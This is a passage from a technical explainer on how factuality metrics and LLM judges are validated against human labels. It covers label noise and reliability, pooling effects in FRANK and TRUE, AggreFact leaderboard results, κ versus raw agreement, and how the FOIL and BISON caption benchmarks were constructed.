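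The procedure favored the models in two other ways. If the adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, the final label was decided by a majority vote among five labels: the original, the two models' and the two adjudicators'. The adjudicators' votes canceled out, so two models that agreed could outvote the original label. Nobody rechecked the cases in which the original label and both models agreed, which made up more than 80 percent of each dataset. If all three were wrong, both models were still scored as correct.

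An experiment on a different task suggests that model verdicts sway annotators. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowd workers tag quotes from community conversations with themes. Some workers saw tags suggested by a language model. They adopted many of these tags and were more confident than workers without suggestions, but no faster. Evaluating the models against the assisted labels significantly raised their measured performance. The effect may be weaker in factuality work, because checking a date is less subjective than choosing a theme, but suggestions could still sway annotators when they judge what an article implies.

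One way to measure how far a confident explanation can sway adjudicators would be to mix false allegations into their cases, each with a plausible reason and a quoted passage, and record the share they accept. It would also help to have adjudicators record their own verdict before they see the model's. Without such controls, LLM-assisted corrections are useful for finding overlooked errors but are weak evidence that the assisting models are better than their benchmark scores.

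### How random errors lower a correlation

Even annotators who follow the right rule make random mistakes, and these lower the correlation of every metric. Let T be a text's true score, M the metric's score and L = T + E its label, where the error E averages zero and is unrelated to both T and M. The errors add to the spread of the labels but not to their covariance with the metric:

cov(M, L) = cov(M, T)

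var(L) = var(T) + var(E)

Reliability, R, is the share of the labels' variance that comes from the true scores, or var(T) / var(L). Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the observed correlation:

r(M, L) = cov(M, T) / (sd(M) × sd(L)) = r(M, T) × √R

If the reliability is 0.7 and the metric's true correlation is 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √0.7, or about 0.42.

More annotators raise the reliability. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of K votes from the reliability of one:

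R_K = K × R_1 / (1 + (K − 1) × R_1)

FRANK's κ of 0.58 can serve as a rough estimate of the reliability of a single vote. Three votes together then have a reliability of 0.81, and a metric with a true correlation of 0.5 with human judgment would show a correlation of 0.45. These figures are approximate because the calculation assumes that votes are averaged, while FRANK takes a majority vote.

Yes-or-no labels need a different assumption, because an annotator who makes an error on a consistent text can only mark it inconsistent. The formula still holds if, among texts with the same true label, the annotators' errors are unrelated to the metric's score. R is then the correlation between two independent rounds of labeling. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) relies on the same condition to correct a judge's measured error rates when the annotators' own error rates are known.

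In principle, dividing an observed correlation by √R recovers the true one. Charles Spearman published this correction in 1904. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, show that it can fail badly when the reliability is low and poorly estimated. They compared two measures of how hard images are for a neural network to learn, separately for each of 100 image classes. Both measures contain noise, so they divided by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In 70 of the classes, the corrected correlation was above 1 in size, which is impossible. They recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero.

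Readers need to know how reliable the labels are to judge how much noise matters. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) reviews models that rate how safe streets look and notes that studies of these models rarely report label reliability alongside the models' agreement with people.

Random errors lower all metrics' correlations by the same factor, so they don't favor one metric over another. If the labels have a reliability of 0.7, true correlations of 0.5 and 0.4 become 0.42 and 0.33. The smaller gap is harder to detect in a small sample, but more texts or more votes will reveal the correct order.

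### How systematic errors change the ranking of metrics

More data doesn't remove a systematic error in the labels. Suppose that 100 three-sentence summaries include 40 without errors, 30 with one wrong sentence and 30 with three. Under the strict rule, which allows no wrong sentences, 40 are consistent. Annotators who tolerate one wrong sentence accept 70. If metric A accepts only the 40 error-free summaries and metric B accepts the same 70 as the annotators, B agrees with the labels on all 100 summaries and A on only 70, even though A follows the strict rule.

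| | Correlation with strict labels | Correlation with lenient labels |
|---|---|---|
| Metric A (strict) | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Metric B (lenient) | 0.53 | 1.00 |

The wrong metric ranks first when metrics are scored against the lenient labels, and collecting 100,000 such labels would only make that ranking look more certain. The lenient annotators could also agree perfectly with one another, so a high κ would not rule out this error.

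An experiment by Valjakka and colleagues shows how much the labeling rule can matter. Three small language models each answered 300 questions, and seven LLM judges labeled the 900 answers twice. The first prompt asked for faithfulness to the short reference answer, and the second asked for factual correctness, the rule used for the human labels. The table gives each judge's κ with the human labels, averaged over the three answering models.

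| Judge | Support by the reference | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.19 | 0.72 |

GPT-5.4 moved from last place to second. Under the first prompt, it applied the stated rule literally and labeled 297 of Mistral 7B's 300 answers as hallucinated, while the human annotator labeled 153. Removing extra details from the answers cut the false alarm rate under this rule from 52.9 to 23.2 percent.

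The second prompt was also longer and more structured, so Valjakka and colleagues tested whether that explained the improvement for GPT-5-mini. A structured version of the first prompt brought no detectable improvement, and a terse version of the second did not reduce agreement with the human labels, so the difference came from the rule.

The 900 human labels come from one person, since the second annotator labeled only 300 answers to measure agreement. The researchers did not record how often the annotators looked up facts. Because the labels follow the correctness rule, the study can't show how the judges would rank if the labels recorded whether a source supports each answer. Summary benchmarks use that kind of label, and a judge that accepts true statements missing from the source would lose points on them.

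FRANK probably contains a systematic error of a different kind, because its workers tended to overlook pronouns that refer to no one in the summary. Where they did, a metric that ignores such pronouns will match the labels and one that detects them will not, so FRANK may rank the first metric too high.

Labels that adjudicators revised with a model's help carry a similar risk. If the adjudicators adopted some of the model's mistakes, later metrics built on the same or a similar model would score higher for repeating them. *Verify with Caution* (2025), a study of where factuality metrics fail, acknowledges that its analysis assumes highly accurate and largely unambiguous human labels. Most tests of metrics make the same assumption.

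### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

A good metric can agree with one annotator better than a second annotator does, so agreement between annotators isn't an upper limit on a metric's score, though people sometimes treat it as one. Two independent sets of labels with a reliability of 0.7 correlate at 0.7, because both contain errors. A perfect metric has no errors of its own, so by the formula above it would correlate with either set at √0.7, or about 0.84.

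In *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) observed this when they audited caption benchmarks. They held out one human rating at a time and compared it with the average of the other people's ratings of the same caption. They then compared the held-out rating with each metric's score. The results below are Kendall's τ for captions rated above the lowest score. They cover three LLM judges that were given the image and several human-written captions and were not trained on these ratings.

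| Test set | Other people's ratings | Three LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris | 0.311 | 0.328–0.335 |
| Spica | 0.302 | 0.331–0.339 |

All three judges scored significantly higher than the human ratings on both Polaris and Spica, but most metrics scored significantly lower (22 of 31 on Polaris and 19 of 30 on Spica). On a third set, Flickr8k-Expert, the human ratings reached 0.525 and no metric scored significantly higher.

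A metric can predict one person's rating better than the average of several other people's ratings does, because that average still contains noise. Suppose a single rating has a reliability of 0.4. It correlates at 0.40 with another single rating and at 0.55 with the average of five others. A metric that correlates at 0.9 with the true score would correlate with the single rating at 0.9 × √0.4, or 0.57. The test still depends on information from human raters, and each of them may see things that the metric misses.

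Some studies use √R itself as the upper limit, as *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) does for ratings of how authentic images look. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) calculates a limit of about 0.30 for average worker ratings by occupation, whose estimated reliability is only 0.093. It warns that this limit depends on assumptions about measurement error and isn't universal.

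The most important assumption is that the metric and the labels don't share errors. If the metric and the annotators both miss the same missing pronouns or both accept summaries that are mostly right, their shared errors raise the correlation, and the metric can exceed √R without being accurate. A score above human agreement therefore doesn't show whether the metric is good at checking facts or makes the same mistakes as the annotators. Carefully relabeling the texts on which the metric and the labels disagree would help, but finding shared errors requires checking texts on which they agree.

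## What can a correlation with human labels show?

A high correlation doesn't prove that a metric checks facts, even if every human label is right. Some systems and datasets contain far more errors than others, so a metric can correlate well with the labels just by giving lower scores to all the summaries from the worst systems and datasets. Pagnoni and colleagues saw signs of this in FRANK. They plotted the scores of two metrics, FEQA and FactCC, against the human scores, then fitted one line to all the summaries and a separate line to each system's summaries on each dataset. For both metrics, the overall line was much steeper than the separate ones, and FEQA's separate lines were almost flat.

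### How pooling inflates a correlation

Suppose that two systems each write four summaries:

| System | Human scores | Metric scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 |
| B | 0.7, 0.9, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 |

The metric gives 0.1 and 0.2 to the two summaries from system A that people scored 0.2, and it gives the same pair of scores to the two that people scored 0.4. Its scores therefore carry no information about which of A's summaries are better, and the correlation is zero. The same is true of system B. But over all eight summaries, Pearson's r is high:

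r = 0.70 / √(0.58 × 1.00) = 0.92

The only reason is that people and the metric both score B above A.

FRANK is prone to this problem because its annotators found errors in 43 percent of the CNN/DM summaries and 92 percent of the XSum summaries. A program that gave every CNN/DM summary a 1 and every XSum summary a 0, without reading any articles, would have a correlation between 0.5 and 0.9 with the human scores, depending on how many sentences are wrong in each faulty CNN/DM summary. A metric that rewards copied wording will also separate the two datasets, because XSum systems paraphrase more than CNN/DM systems do.

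### Partial correlation

Pagnoni and colleagues therefore used partial correlation, which removes the differences between groups. FRANK has nine groups, one for each combination of system and dataset. Each score is replaced by its distance from the group's average, called a residual:

metric residual = metric score − average metric score in the group

human residual = human score − average human score in the group

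The partial correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of residuals. In the example, A's human residuals are −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1, and its metric residuals are −0.05, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. B has the same residuals, so the partial correlation is zero.

The second formula in the paper's appendix has a misprint and starts from the metric's score instead of the human score. As printed, it gives 0.45 in the example and can never give a negative result. The published table contains negative values, such as −0.02 for QAGS on XSum, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

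Partial correlation can be too strict. If a metric gives one system low scores because it detects that system's many errors, the metric is working correctly, but subtracting the averages removes this correctly detected difference between systems. A partial correlation shows only whether a metric can distinguish better summaries from worse ones by the same system on the same dataset.

### FRANK's results in 2021

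These are the partial Pearson correlations that Pagnoni and colleagues published for eight of their metrics:

| Metric | All summaries | CNN/DM | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore (precision) | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| FactCC | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| DAE | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| OpenIE | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| BLEU | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| QAGS | 0.06 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
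| FEQA | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

OpenIE is a simple baseline that extracts subject-relation-object statements and looks for matches. BLEU, like ROUGE, measures overlap with the reference summary, while BERTScore here compares the summary with the article.

All of these correlations are low. Even BERTScore, at 0.27, accounts for only about 7 percent (0.27 squared) of the variation in human scores within the groups. ROUGE-1, which cannot check facts, came close to two metrics built to do so. QAGS reached 0.545 on CNN/DM summaries in its developers' own test but only 0.13 on FRANK's. DAE was at a disadvantage because its model could read only 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) of article and summary combined, which cut off most of a typical CNN/DM article.

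Which metric ranks first also depends on the correlation coefficient. FactCC has the highest Spearman rank correlation, at 0.30, while BERTScore has 0.24. The paper's main text reports a Spearman correlation of 0.35 for BERTScore, but the table lists 0.35 as its Pearson correlation on CNN/DM.

**CNN/DM and XSum.** Every metric designed to check facts did badly on XSum, which Pagnoni and colleagues attribute to its many out-of-article errors. Part of the drop from CNN/DM occurs because a correlation shrinks when nearly all the labels are the same. Suppose a metric flags 70 percent of faulty summaries and accepts 70 percent of consistent ones. Its correlation with yes-or-no labels is 0.40 if 43 percent of the summaries are faulty, as on CNN/DM, but 0.23 if 92 percent are, as on XSum. BERTScore's drop from 0.35 to 0.18 is about that size. FactCC and DAE dropped far more, so they probably detect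 XSum's errors less well. FactCC was trained only on CNN/DM data.

The Spearman results for XSum are quite different: 0.28 for DAE, 0.25 for FactCC and −0.45 for OpenIE. Ranking the residuals is a likely cause. Each XSum summary is one sentence, so its human score is 0 or 1, and most are 0. Subtracting a system's average score turns all of its zeros into the same negative number, which differs from system to system. Ranking the residuals then sorts the zeros by system, which brings back the differences that partial correlation was meant to remove. The Pearson figures are safer for XSum.

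**Error types.** Pagnoni and colleagues left out one group of errors at a time and measured how far the partial correlation fell, to find out which errors each metric detected. Most of the correlation for BERTScore and ROUGE-L came from statements that readers could not verify from the article. FactCC did best on frame errors, such as a wrong name or date, but barely detected discourse errors, even though its training data included swapped pronouns. DAE did best on discourse errors. Discourse errors made up only about 13 percent of all errors, so the results for them are less certain.

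Guo, Clavel and colleagues (2022), in *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency*, repeated the analysis with BERTScore, BARTScore and a newer version of DAE. BARTScore measures how likely a language model would be to generate the summary from the article. The three metrics had similar partial correlations, with BARTScore ahead on CNN/DM and DAE ahead on XSum. But this time DAE did best on unverifiable statements and poorly on discourse errors. Guo and colleagues attribute the poor result to DAE judging each grammatical link separately, while Pagnoni and colleagues had suggested that this helped it with discourse errors, but neither team tested its explanation.

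DAE's lead on XSum may also come from its training. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* that the newer version was trained on labels that Maynez and colleagues had collected. FRANK took its XSum summaries from the same collection.

On CNN/DM, the entailment metrics (FactCC and DAE) and QAGS did significantly worse on summaries from pretrained systems. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that the artificial errors used to train entailment metrics resemble the mistakes of older systems. Pretrained systems also make fewer errors, but this explains little of the drop. For the metric in the 70 percent example, lowering the error rate from 55 percent (the older systems' average) to 26 percent (the pretrained systems' average) would reduce the correlation only from 0.40 to 0.36.

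### Is one metric really better than another?

BERTScore's 0.27 and FactCC's 0.20 come from the same summaries, so a test that treats them as two independent samples would be wrong. Pagnoni and colleagues used the Williams test, which takes into account how strongly the two metrics correlate with each other. With r₁ and r₂ for the metrics' correlations with the human scores, r₁₂ for their correlation with each other and n for the number of summaries:

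t = (r₁ − r₂) × √((n − 1)(1 + r₁₂)) / √(2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + (r₁ + r₂)²(1 − r₁₂)³/4)

K = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂

BERTScore and FactCC correlate with each other at 0.27, and n is 2,250. K is then 0.843, and:

t = 0.07 × 53.44 / 1.308 = 2.9

A t above about 1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level, so BERTScore's lead looks real. If the two metrics had correlated with each other at 0.9, t would have been 7.7. Metrics that similar make mostly the same mistakes, so a difference of 0.07 would be much harder to explain by chance.

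However, the test assumes that the 2,250 summaries are independent, which they are not, because they cover only 500 articles, with four or five summaries each. An article about several people with similar names may mislead one metric on every summary of it, so the fifth summary adds less information than the first.

A common correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of summaries per article and ρ measures how similar the results are for summaries of the same article. With m = 4.5 and ρ = 0.3, the effective sample is about 1,100 summaries and t falls to 2.0, which is barely significant. If extra summaries of the same article added no information, the effective sample would be 500 and t would be 1.3. A better approach is to repeatedly draw random samples of whole articles and count how often BERTScore still leads.

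### Ranking systems and judging single summaries

FRANK's correlations are summary-level, meaning that each summary is one data point. A system-level correlation instead averages each system's scores and compares the averages. The two can give opposite results. In the first example, the metric ranks the two systems correctly but cannot rank the summaries within either system.

A metric can also rank each system's summaries perfectly but put the systems themselves in the wrong order. Suppose people give system A's two summaries 0.2 and 0.4 and system B's 0.7 and 0.9. A metric biased toward A's style might give A's summaries 0.6 and 0.8 and B's 0.3 and 0.5.

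A developer who wants to know which of two systems makes fewer errors needs a metric with good system-level results, while someone who wants to block faulty summaries needs one with good summary-level results. System-level correlations are hard to estimate because there are so few systems. FRANK has five for CNN/DM, and with five data points even a correlation of 0.87 is not significant at the 5 percent level.

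*TRUE* objects that system-level correlations are of little use to people who need to judge a single text. It names FRANK as an example of work that reports them, which is not quite fair, since FRANK's published coefficients are summary-level. But part of the objection applies to any correlation. A user cannot work out from a coefficient of 0.27 how many faulty summaries a filter would catch or how many good ones it would block.

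*TRUE* instead converts 11 datasets from summarization, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrasing to yes-or-no labels, and reports AUC rather than a correlation. The conversion is simple for FEVER, a collection of claims about Wikipedia articles, where supported claims count as consistent and all others as inconsistent. It is harsher for SummEval, where a summary counts as consistent only if all three experts gave it 5 out of 5, so a summary rated 5, 5 and 4 gets the same label as one rated 1 by all three. For PAWS, a paraphrasing dataset, the paraphrase labels serve as consistency labels, although a sentence can be consistent with another without being a paraphrase of it.

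With one kind of label, researchers can compare a metric's results across very different tasks. But AUC does not solve the pooling problem, as the results for the summarization datasets suggest:

| Metric | FRANK (both sources) | SummEval (CNN/DM) | QAGS data (CNN/DM) | QAGS data (XSum) | Maynez and colleagues (XSum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 0.894 | 0.805 | 0.821 | 0.838 | 0.779 |
| Q² | 0.878 | 0.788 | 0.835 | 0.709 | 0.687 |
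| BERTScore | 0.843 | 0.772 | 0.691 | 0.495 | 0.628 |
| FactCC | 0.764 | 0.759 | 0.764 | 0.649 | 0.594 |
| Word overlap | 0.761 | 0.614 | 0.638 | 0.511 | 0.462 |

ANLI is a large entailment classifier, and Q² is a question-answering metric that uses entailment to compare answers. Every metric did at least as well on FRANK as on any other summarization dataset, and FRANK is the only one of these datasets that mixes CNN/DM and XSum. Simple word overlap scored 0.761 on FRANK but was close to guessing on the two XSum datasets.

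Pooling CNN/DM and XSum probably explains much of this. Most of FRANK's consistent summaries come from CNN/DM, while most of the inconsistent ones come from XSum, so many of the pairs that AUC compares have one summary from each. A rule that accepts every CNN/DM summary and rejects every XSum summary would reject about 63 percent of the inconsistent summaries and accept about 90 percent of the consistent ones. Its AUC would be about 0.76, the same as FactCC's. Computing AUC separately for CNN/DM and XSum would remove this advantage.

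### Results for newer systems and metrics

The same problem affects a more recent test of LLM judges on FRANK. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports balanced accuracy, which averages the share of consistent texts that a metric accepts and the share of inconsistent texts that it rejects. Guessing yields 50 percent. Bai and colleagues chose this measure over correlation because they consider correlations hard to compare across models. GPT-5 scored 76.5 percent without examples in the prompt, o3 scored 75.5 and GPT-4o 74.4. Bai and colleagues also trained a model with only 8 billion parameters on planted errors, and it scored 77.2.

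The rule that only tells CNN/DM from XSum would also score about 76 percent, so these numbers are less impressive than they look. The paper gives one figure per model for the whole benchmark, so readers can't tell how well GPT-5 did within each dataset. Bai and colleagues also accepted an answer if it matched any annotator's label, which makes disputed summaries easier to get right.

Tang and colleagues avoided both kinds of pooling in AggreFact, a benchmark that combines nine sets of labeled summaries. They kept CNN/DM and XSum apart and grouped the summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. The XSum half has no separate FRANK portion, apparently because the collection by Maynez and colleagues already covered those summaries. The labels for 98 summaries conflicted between the two sources, and Tang and colleagues corrected them by hand.

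The balanced accuracies below are for the CNN/DM summaries from FRANK:

| Metric | Three older systems (523 summaries) | BERTSum (175) | BART (175) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 77.3% | 64.6% | 54.7% |
| SummaC-Conv | 72.8% | 63.4% | 60.1% |
| DAE | 70.4% | 57.4% | 69.9% |
| ChatGPT, yes-or-no prompt | 69.4% | 58.3% | 51.9% |
| QuestEval | 66.9% | 55.6% | 62.6% |

QAFactEval and QuestEval use question answering, and SummaC-Conv uses entailment between pairs of sentences. QAFactEval was the best metric on the older systems but was close to chance on BART, the newest of the five. Balanced accuracy does not depend on how common errors are, so BART's lower error rate cannot explain the drop. This supports the suggestion that newer systems' errors are harder for metrics to detect. But only about 40 of BART's 175 summaries are likely to be faulty, so each figure for BART could be off by about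 9 points in either direction.

On the CNN/DM summaries in AggreFact, metrics scored about 10 points lower on the newest systems than on the oldest. The oldest systems produced 70 percent of the test summaries, so an overall score mostly measures how well a metric detects errors that newer systems rarely make. Results on XSum were more mixed, and some metrics did best on the newest systems.

AggreFact is now part of a larger benchmark, LLM-AggreFact. Its leaderboard, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, ranks models on 11 datasets by whether they can tell if a document supports a claim. The leaderboard computes balanced accuracy separately for each dataset and averages the results, so a model can't raise its score just by distinguishing CNN/DM from XSum. The CNN/DM test set has 558 claims, almost exactly the size of AggreFact's set for the newest systems. If the two sets contain the same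 summaries, about three in ten come from FRANK, and BART wrote all of those.

Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, list the leaderboard's results as of November 2026 and add their own system, which combines the answers of three commercial models. They founded the company that sells the system.

| System | Average of 11 datasets | CNN/DM | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5% | 76.5% | 75.0% |
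| nimble-v4-max | 79.5% | 67.6% | 78.6% |
| Clef | 79.0% | 67.3% | 75.7% |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7% | 65.5% | 77.9% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7% | 67.2% | 75.5% |

GauntletScore has the best CNN/DM result on the leaderboard, 6 points ahead of the next best, a smaller model not in the table. But only 57 of the 558 claims are unsupported. GauntletScore caught 33 of them, and one of its component models caught 21 on its own. Catching one more unsupported claim raises balanced accuracy by 0.9 points, so a 6-point lead amounts to about seven claims. Hobbs and Hinson give a 95 percent interval of 69.8 to 83.0 for their score.

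The other four systems show no clear progress on CNN/DM over the metrics that Tang and colleagues tested. QuestEval, from 2021, scored 70.2 percent, plus or minus 3.2 points, on AggreFact's newest CNN/DM summaries. On XSum, the best result rose from 70.2 percent for DAE to 78.6 percent for nimble-v4-max. The comparison somewhat favors the older metrics, because Tang and colleagues set each metric's cut-off on similar summaries, while LLM-AggreFact tests models without such tuning. CNN/DM also has only 57 unsupported claims, so a few wrong labels would visibly change the scores.

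### Correlation and agreement

A correlation is not affected by systematic differences in scale. A judge that scores every summary 0.2 lower than people do still has a correlation of 1 with their scores. This matters for LLM judges, because users often take their verdicts at face value, but not much for BERTScore, whose scores mean little until someone chooses a cut-off.

Raw agreement, the share of cases in which the judge and the human give the same verdict, includes matches that happen by chance. κ corrects for these. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared both measures for 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, where the task is to pick the better of two chatbot answers. Raw agreement was 0.34 to 0.41 higher than κ for every judge. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 0.85 and a κ of 0.51.

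Chance agreement would have to be 69 percent to explain the whole gap between those two numbers, but two equally common verdicts match by chance only 50 percent of the time. The raw figure leaves out cases that people called a tie, and the κ figure probably includes them. The rankings did not carry over between benchmarks, which is more useful to know when choosing a judge. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can recognize objectively correct answers.

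Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested whether a high correlation is enough. They had 54 LLM judges compare 1,994 machine-written answers with reference answers. This task differs from checking a summary against its source. Three trained annotators scored the same answers as 0, 0.5 or 1. To pass the first step, a judge needed a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score, and 36 of the 54 passed.

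The second step used κ. Han and colleagues computed each judge's average κ with the three annotators and compared it with the annotators' κ with one another:

z = (judge's κ − average human κ) / standard deviation of the human κ values

A judge failed if z was below −1, meaning it agreed with people clearly less than they agreed with each other. Only 27 of the 36 judges passed. GPT-4o, for instance, had a correlation of 0.82 but failed with a z of −1.55. The cut-off of −1 is a choice, and the standard deviation comes from only three pairs of annotators. With a cut-off of −1.96, a common threshold for statistical significance, 33 judges would have passed.

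Han and colleagues conclude that correlation alone is insufficient, which is true in principle. They illustrate it with an imaginary judge that scores 0.3 too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a κ of only 0.45. None of the 36 judges in their data is such a case. All 27 that passed the κ test had correlations of at least 0.826, and the nine that failed had correlations of 0.823 or less. Raising the correlation threshold from 0.80 to 0.825 would have selected the same judges without using κ.

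## How were FOIL and BISON built?

FOIL and BISON pair a right item with a wrong one instead of collecting human labels for machine-written texts. Both draw on COCO (Common Objects in Context), a Microsoft dataset of everyday photographs. Each photograph has at least five human-written captions and an annotation listing which of 91 kinds of object appear in it. Both benchmarks began as tests for models that connect language with images, and other researchers later used them to test metrics.

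### Making a false caption for FOIL

Shekhar and colleagues wanted false captions that differ from true ones in a single word. An earlier method by Ding and colleagues often changed more. For example, it paired a caption about two elephants in a grass field with one about a herd of giraffes in a dirt field, so a model could detect the mismatch from any of three differences. The method could also produce captions that were true.

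FOIL's method has four steps. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph shows cyclists approaching a bird, and the foil caption has the word "dog" in place of "bird."

1. The researchers paired nouns for objects in the same COCO supercategory, such as animals or vehicles. They skipped names of more than one word, such as "traffic light", which left 73 nouns in 11 supercategories. Any noun can replace any other in its group, and this gives 472 pairs if "bird → dog" and "dog → bird" count separately. "Bird" is one of ten animals, so it has nine possible replacements.
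2. They randomly assigned 256 of the pairs to the training set and 216 to the test set. If "bird → dog" is a test pair, no training caption replaces "bird" with "dog", so a model can't memorize that replacement. It still sees both words in other pairs.
3. They replaced a noun only if at least two of the photograph's captions used it, which suggests that the object is easy to see. The replacement also had to be missing from COCO's list of objects in the photograph. "Bird → dog" therefore qualifies if two people mentioned the bird and the list includes no dog. This step produced 3.3 million candidate captions.
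4. They kept the candidates that a captioning model, Neuraltalk, found likeliest for the photograph. The caption with the dog competes with versions that have a sheep instead, and with versions that keep the bird but turn the bicycles into motorcycles.

The last step is meant to remove foils that a model could reject just because they sound odd. Neuraltalk's loss, l, measures how far a caption is from the one Neuraltalk would generate for the photograph. Shekhar and colleagues used 1 − l as a proxy for the caption's probability and kept about one candidate in 11.

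FOIL has 297,268 datapoints from 97,847 images, with 197,788 datapoints in the training set and 99,480 in the test set. Each datapoint consists of an image, an original caption and its foil. Shekhar and colleagues describe the last step as choosing the hardest foil for each image, but there are about three datapoints per image, so they probably chose one foil for each original caption that they could alter.

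The supercategories are very unequal in size. Animals, vehicles and sports equipment account for 55 percent of the test foils, while the "outdoor" group has only 107 foils. An overall score on FOIL therefore depends mostly on a few kinds of object.

### Foils that are true

Step 3 doesn't guarantee that a foil is false, because an object can be visible in a photograph without appearing in COCO's list. One original caption describes a cat next to an opened laptop, and the program changed "laptop" to "keyboard". An open laptop has a keyboard, and all three people who rated the foil called it correct.

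In another caption, the program mistook the color orange for the fruit and produced "Blue and banana large birds". All three raters accepted it too. Shekhar and colleagues suggest that the raters read it as a metaphor. The phrase is also easy to recognize as odd without looking at the photograph.

Some of the original captions are also wrong. One calls a bicycle a motorcycle, and another misspells "brown" as "drown". Raters marked both as errors, but the benchmark labels both captions correct. People checked only a sample of the finished dataset, so similar errors remain in the rest.

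### FOIL's three tasks

Shekhar and colleagues asked models to decide whether a caption was correct, find the wrong word in a foil and choose the right replacement. The human figures come from 738 native English speakers, who judged the 984 captions mentioned earlier.

| Task | Guessing | Best model in 2017 | Majority of three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the caption correct or a foil? | 50.00% | 64.14% | 92.89% |
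| Which content word is wrong? | 15.87% | 33.69% | 97.00% |
| Which word should replace it? | 1.38% | 22.16% | not tested |

The 97 percent covers only foils that people had already recognized as wrong.

All three raters judged 76.32 percent of the captions correctly. If they had made mistakes independently, the majority would have been correct on about 98 percent. It was correct on 92.89 percent, which suggests that the mistakes were concentrated on certain captions, probably including the faulty items above.

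The best model on the first task, HieCoAtt, was designed to answer questions about images. It accepted 91.89 percent of the correct captions but recognized only 36.38 percent of the foils as false. A model that saw only the text scored 55.62 percent. Shekhar and colleagues took this as evidence that it is hard to identify foils from their wording alone, although later text-only models did much better.

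Models missed more foils when the original word and its replacement were similar in meaning or when either word was common in the captions. Results for some word pairs were extreme, with one model detecting none of the foils that replaced "motorcycle" with "airplane" and all of those that replaced "racket" with "glove".

Tests of metrics use a different task. *DENEB* (Matsuda, 2024) describes a test that samples one correct caption and its foil for each of about 32,000 test images, and the metric must score the correct caption higher. This is easier than judging a caption on its own, because the metric can compare the two. Shekhar and colleagues had made the same point about multiple-choice tests. The 98.2 percent that *DISCODE* (2025) reports for its metric on FOIL therefore isn't comparable with the 64.14 percent for HieCoAtt or the 92.89 percent for people.

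### Why BISON changes the image

BISON was a response to a problem in image retrieval, where a system searches a collection for the photograph that fits a caption. The usual test counts a search as correct only if the system finds the photograph the caption was written for. But a caption such as "There is a green clock in the street" may fit several photographs.

Hu, Misra and van der Maaten examined 376 apparent errors by SCAN, one of the best retrieval systems at the time. In 211 of these (56.1 percent), SCAN had retrieved a photograph that the caption described correctly.

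That share probably doesn't hold for all retrieval errors. According to the supplement, one expert reviewed only searches where the intended photograph missed the top five but ranked better than tenth, and looked for any retrieved photograph that fit the caption. These near misses are more likely than other errors to include a good match.

The researchers also doubted caption metrics. They asked people to rate the correctness of machine-written captions from 1 to 5, and found that four common metrics (BLEU-4, CIDEr-D, METEOR and SPICE) tracked the ratings poorly. All four score a caption by comparing it with reference captions. People rated "A couple of zebra standing next to each other" 4 for correctness, but its CIDEr-D score was low because the references were worded differently.

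### Choosing a caption that fits only one photograph

Hu, Misra and van der Maaten built BISON from COCO's 40,504 validation photographs in three steps:

1. A program averaged the embeddings of all the words in a photograph's captions, then looked for the photograph with the most similar average. The original photograph became the positive image and its neighbor the negative one. This gave 67,564 pairs, so some photographs must have had more than one neighbor, although the paper mentions only the nearest.
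2. Annotators saw both photographs and the positive image's five captions. They picked a caption that described the positive image but not the negative one, or "none of the above". They found a suitable caption for 61,861 pairs.
3. Two other annotators saw the chosen caption and both photographs, without knowing which was positive. They could answer that the caption fit one photograph, the other, both or neither. The researchers kept an example only if both annotators picked the positive image, which left 54,253 examples.

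One caption is "Plates filled with carrots and beets on a white table." The search in step 1 might pair its photograph with another picture of vegetables on plates. A caption that mentioned only vegetables would then fit both pictures, so an annotator in step 2 should choose the more specific caption instead.

The paper lists human accuracy on BISON as 100 percent because step 3 removed every example in which either annotator chose the wrong photograph.

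A new group of people would probably score a little lower. Both annotators chose the positive image for 87.7 percent of the captions in step 3. If every caption was equally difficult and the annotators erred independently, each was right about 94 percent of the time (√0.877), and new people would be too. If all the failures came from unclear captions, which step 3 removed, new people would be right nearly every time. The true figure is probably between these two estimates.

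### BISON's first results

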